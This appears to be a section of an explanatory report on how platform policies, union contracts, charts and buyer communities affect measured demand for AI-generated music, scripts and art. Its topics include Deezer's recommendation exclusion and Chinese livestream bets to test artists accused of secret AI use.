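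The BBC accepted the limits on records partly because its officials generally agreed, until at least the mid-1960s, that music on the radio should be live where possible. The limits also encouraged the BBC to record its own sessions with bands, including the Beatles. Some of those recordings became an admired part of British pop history, so the limits helped shape listeners' tastes.

Commercial stations faced limits too. In 1988 established local stations paid PPL 4 percent of their first £1.25 million of net advertising revenue, and 7 percent of the rest, to play nine hours of recorded music a day, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. That year the competition regulator called for an end to needle time limits, and the government agreed, so PPL could no longer restrict how many hours of records stations played, though it could still charge for them.

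### Hollywood contracts on AI

Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and the deal that ended the strike covered AI, among other subjects (DLA Piper, 2023). A studio can't require a writer to use AI software, must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material, and can't use that material to reduce a writer's credit. Studios can still generate scripts, but they gain less from generating a draft and hiring a writer to fix it.

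The WGA, the writers' union, reports that its current contract keeps all the 2023 protections until May 2030. The contract also requires a company to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but this is a weaker power than a right to refuse.

Viewers had no vote on the contract, which union members approved by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026). The 90 percent approval doesn't measure members' views on AI alone, because the contract also covers pay and rescues the union's health fund, which was a key focus of the negotiations.

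The contract that ended the actors' 2023 strike ran until June 2026 and required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica. Studios also had to notify the actors' union and give it a chance to bargain before using a fully synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise have played.

If people still wrote almost every major-studio script in 2029, the writers' contract would be at least part of the reason. Audience rejection of AI writing could be another, since half of Americans in YouGov's April 2026 poll called AI-written scripts unacceptable. Films from producers outside the contract would be a useful comparison, but they usually have smaller budgets and less famous casts, which also affect ticket sales.

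### Rules on music services, charts and awards

Music services differ widely in how they treat AI songs. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has banned them, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026). 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* describes a less strict policy at Tidal. Spotify relies partly on artists to disclose their use of AI through a feature called AI Credits, according to Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI-generated* (2026). Deezer uses its own detector and announced in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it would start deleting some AI tracks.

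| Service | What it does with fully AI-generated songs |
|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Bans them |
| Tidal | Labels them and keeps them available, but pays no royalties on them |
| Deezer | Labels them, leaves them out of recommendations, and deletes those used for fraud or not streamed for six months |
| Spotify | Asks artists to say how they used AI, while many AI songs remain unlabelled |

A platform's royalty rules can change what listeners find even if it hides no songs. People who generate songs to earn royalties have no reason to upload them to Tidal, so its catalogue may end up with fewer AI songs than Spotify's even if subscribers to both services have the same tastes.

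Charts can differ because some exclude AI-generated music. In January 2026, Sweden's record-industry association kept the song "Jag vet, du är inte min" off the country's official chart because it was mainly AI-generated, although it had topped Spotify's Swedish ranking. The official chart therefore didn't show how popular the song was. Leaving a song off a chart can also reduce its future audience, since some people use charts to decide what to play.

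Awards are even weaker evidence of taste. Under rules introduced in 2023, the Grammys accept work that includes AI material only if the human contribution is meaningful. Fully generated songs are therefore ineligible, and the fact that none had won would not show that voters disliked them.

### What Deezer's exclusion does to its figures

Deezer removed more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Wendel. The exclusion covers both automatic recommendations and playlists compiled by Deezer's editors. Subscribers can still search for an AI song, but they have to know about it already.

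AI songs account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, even with fraudulent streams included. But Deezer's recommendations contain no AI songs, so this share is a poor measure of how listeners would respond if Deezer treated all songs alike. Suppose genuine plays of AI songs make up 0.4 percent of all streams, and half of all streams come from recommendations. AI songs then make up 0.8 percent of the streams that listeners find for themselves. If they did equally well in recommendations, their overall share would double to 0.8 percent. If four-fifths of streams came from recommendations instead, their share would rise fivefold, to 2 percent.

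More generally, if a fraction *r* of streams comes from recommendations and AI songs have a share *s* of all streams, their share without the exclusion would be *s*/(1 − *r*). This estimate could be too low, because people save recommended songs and play them again later. It could also be too high, because if people skipped AI songs, the service would soon recommend fewer of them. Under most plausible assumptions, the share would still be far below AI's share of uploads, so the exclusion explains only part of that gap.

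Deezer's newer policy of deleting AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months could make AI music look more popular than it is. If 10 of 100 AI tracks get all the plays and Deezer deletes the other 90, the average plays per AI track rises tenfold even though total plays stay the same.

We know of no published figures that allow a comparison with a service that recommends AI songs as freely as human ones. Michigan Public reports that listening has shown no sustained rise to match the growth in uploads, but this doesn't show how recommendations affect listening. The Velvet Sundown, an invented band with AI-generated publicity photos, drew many streams in 2025, so an AI act can find an audience, but one example doesn't show how often that happens.

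A service could find out whether leaving AI songs out of recommendations explains their low share by recommending them to only a random half of its users. If listeners skipped labelled AI songs no more often than comparable human ones, the exclusion would explain much of the low share. If they skipped nearly all of them, AI songs would do badly even when recommended.

### How artists respond to a platform's policy

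A platform's rules also change what artists choose to post. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) summarises a study by Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang of two visual art platforms. Creators became less active on one platform after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on the other after it announced a ban on AI-generated art.

The creators' main concerns were that AI would replace them, that AI work was poor and that it infringed copyright. The summary doesn't give the size of the effects, so the platforms may have lost and gained only a few posts or a large part of their human art. The direction of the effects is consistent with Lin's finding that digital artists posted less on DeviantArt after the site introduced an image generator.

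Suppose two sites each receive 1,000 human-made pictures a week. One launches an AI image generator, after which its artists post 800 pictures a week and users add 400 AI-generated ones. The other bans AI art and receives 1,100 human-made pictures. If visitors bookmark pictures at random, AI art will get a third of the bookmarks on the first site and none on the second. An observer could easily conclude that the sites attract people with different tastes, although the difference comes only from what each site offers.

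The figures could also be misleading about whether AI reduces the total amount of human art, because some artists may have moved their posts from a site that welcomed AI to one that banned it. Visitors to the first site would then see less human art, but people who follow the same artists elsewhere might not.

### Buyers who police AI use themselves

In some markets, customers enforce rules against AI use. In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese online communities where people commission drawings of characters in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Members strongly discourage AI use. Many buyers care about the artist's effort and talking to her as she works. Their main worry is that an artist will charge for hand drawing she didn't do.

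When someone suspects an artist of secretly using AI, the two sides may settle the dispute with an *AI duidu*, a bet on a livestreamed drawing. It usually works like this:

1. The accuser or the artist proposes a bet, and they agree on the rules. Each side often stakes two to three times the price of a commission, and a third person holds the money.
2. The artist draws a new picture on a livestream, usually on a subject the accuser has chosen and often revealed only after the stream begins.
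3. Artists and experienced buyers compare her technique with the disputed picture and vote on whether she used AI to make it.
4. The person holding the money pays the winner.

In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that an artist had used AI. Voters often had to prove that they were recognised artists or had spent money on commissions, but participants admitted that some big spenders couldn't recognise AI work.

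The livestream is better evidence than a glance at a finished picture, because it shows whether the artist can draw the way she claims. But it can't prove how she made an earlier picture. A skilled artist might have used AI to save time, and an honest one might draw badly with hundreds of people watching. Refusing to livestream can also look like an admission of guilt, even if the artist is just shy.

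Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people, only three of whom were accused artists. Accusers won 10 of the bets the interviewees described, the parties cancelled eight, and two were still in progress, though some interviewees may have described the same case. None reported a win for the artist. This doesn't show that the accusers were always right, because the researchers mainly recruited people who had posted about such disputes, and an artist who had cleared her name might prefer not to discuss it again.

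False accusations could be common even if buyers are fairly good at spotting AI use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 artists secretly use AI. If buyers correctly suspect 30 of them but also suspect 5 percent of the honest artists, they will wrongly suspect about 48 people, more than the number they catch. One accused artist in the study called off her bet and later reported cyberbullying to the police.

A low share of openly AI-generated work in this market would reflect both what buyers want and what artists fear, but that fear comes largely from buyers' preferences. Buyers pay extra for human drawing and spend time, and sometimes money, checking that they get it, so this is a clear case of people acting on what they say about AI art.

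### Whether platforms and unions are following their audiences

If buyers in these communities enforce a rule they want, music services and film unions may likewise be enforcing rules their audiences want. Deezer's chief executive says the company has seen "clear user demand" for a way to filter out AI music, and large majorities in polls want labels. If so, Deezer's low share of AI streams still reflects listeners' taste, because the company made its rules to suit them.

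This is probably part of the explanation, but Deezer has other reasons for its policy. Leaving AI tracks out of recommendations protects human musicians' royalties, and the company licenses its detector to other businesses. Art platforms need to keep both artists and visitors, so a ban on AI art can make sense even if visitors are indifferent. The Hollywood contract protects writers whether or not viewers care who wrote a film. Needle time restrictions lasted for decades, including years when the BBC knew that listeners wanted more records.

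Differences between services also suggest that listeners' tastes alone don't determine their rules on AI music. Tidal and Spotify both sell subscriptions to large music catalogues, but only Tidal has announced that it won't pay royalties on any fully AI-generated song. Subscribers moving to a service after it restricted AI music, and leaving after it relaxed the restrictions, would be better evidence of demand, provided prices and catalogues stayed the same.

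Deezer has promised to launch its AI filter for search results by the end of 2026, which may soon provide more direct evidence. In its surveys, more than 40 percent of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. If close to that share of Deezer users turn the filter on, the surveys will have predicted behaviour well.

Low use of the filter would be harder to interpret. Some people never open their settings, and many may see no need for the filter because Deezer's recommendations already contain no AI songs. The company could learn more by turning the filter on for a random half of new customers, leaving it off for the rest, and telling both groups how to change it.

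Suppose 10 percent of Deezer customers whose AI-music filter starts off turn it on, and 5 percent of those whose filter starts on turn it off. If the two groups are alike, about 10 percent of customers care enough to avoid AI music, 5 percent care enough to get it back, and 85 percent will keep whichever setting Deezer chooses. Deezer could then report that 95 percent of its customers filter out AI music or that only 10 percent do, depending on the default.
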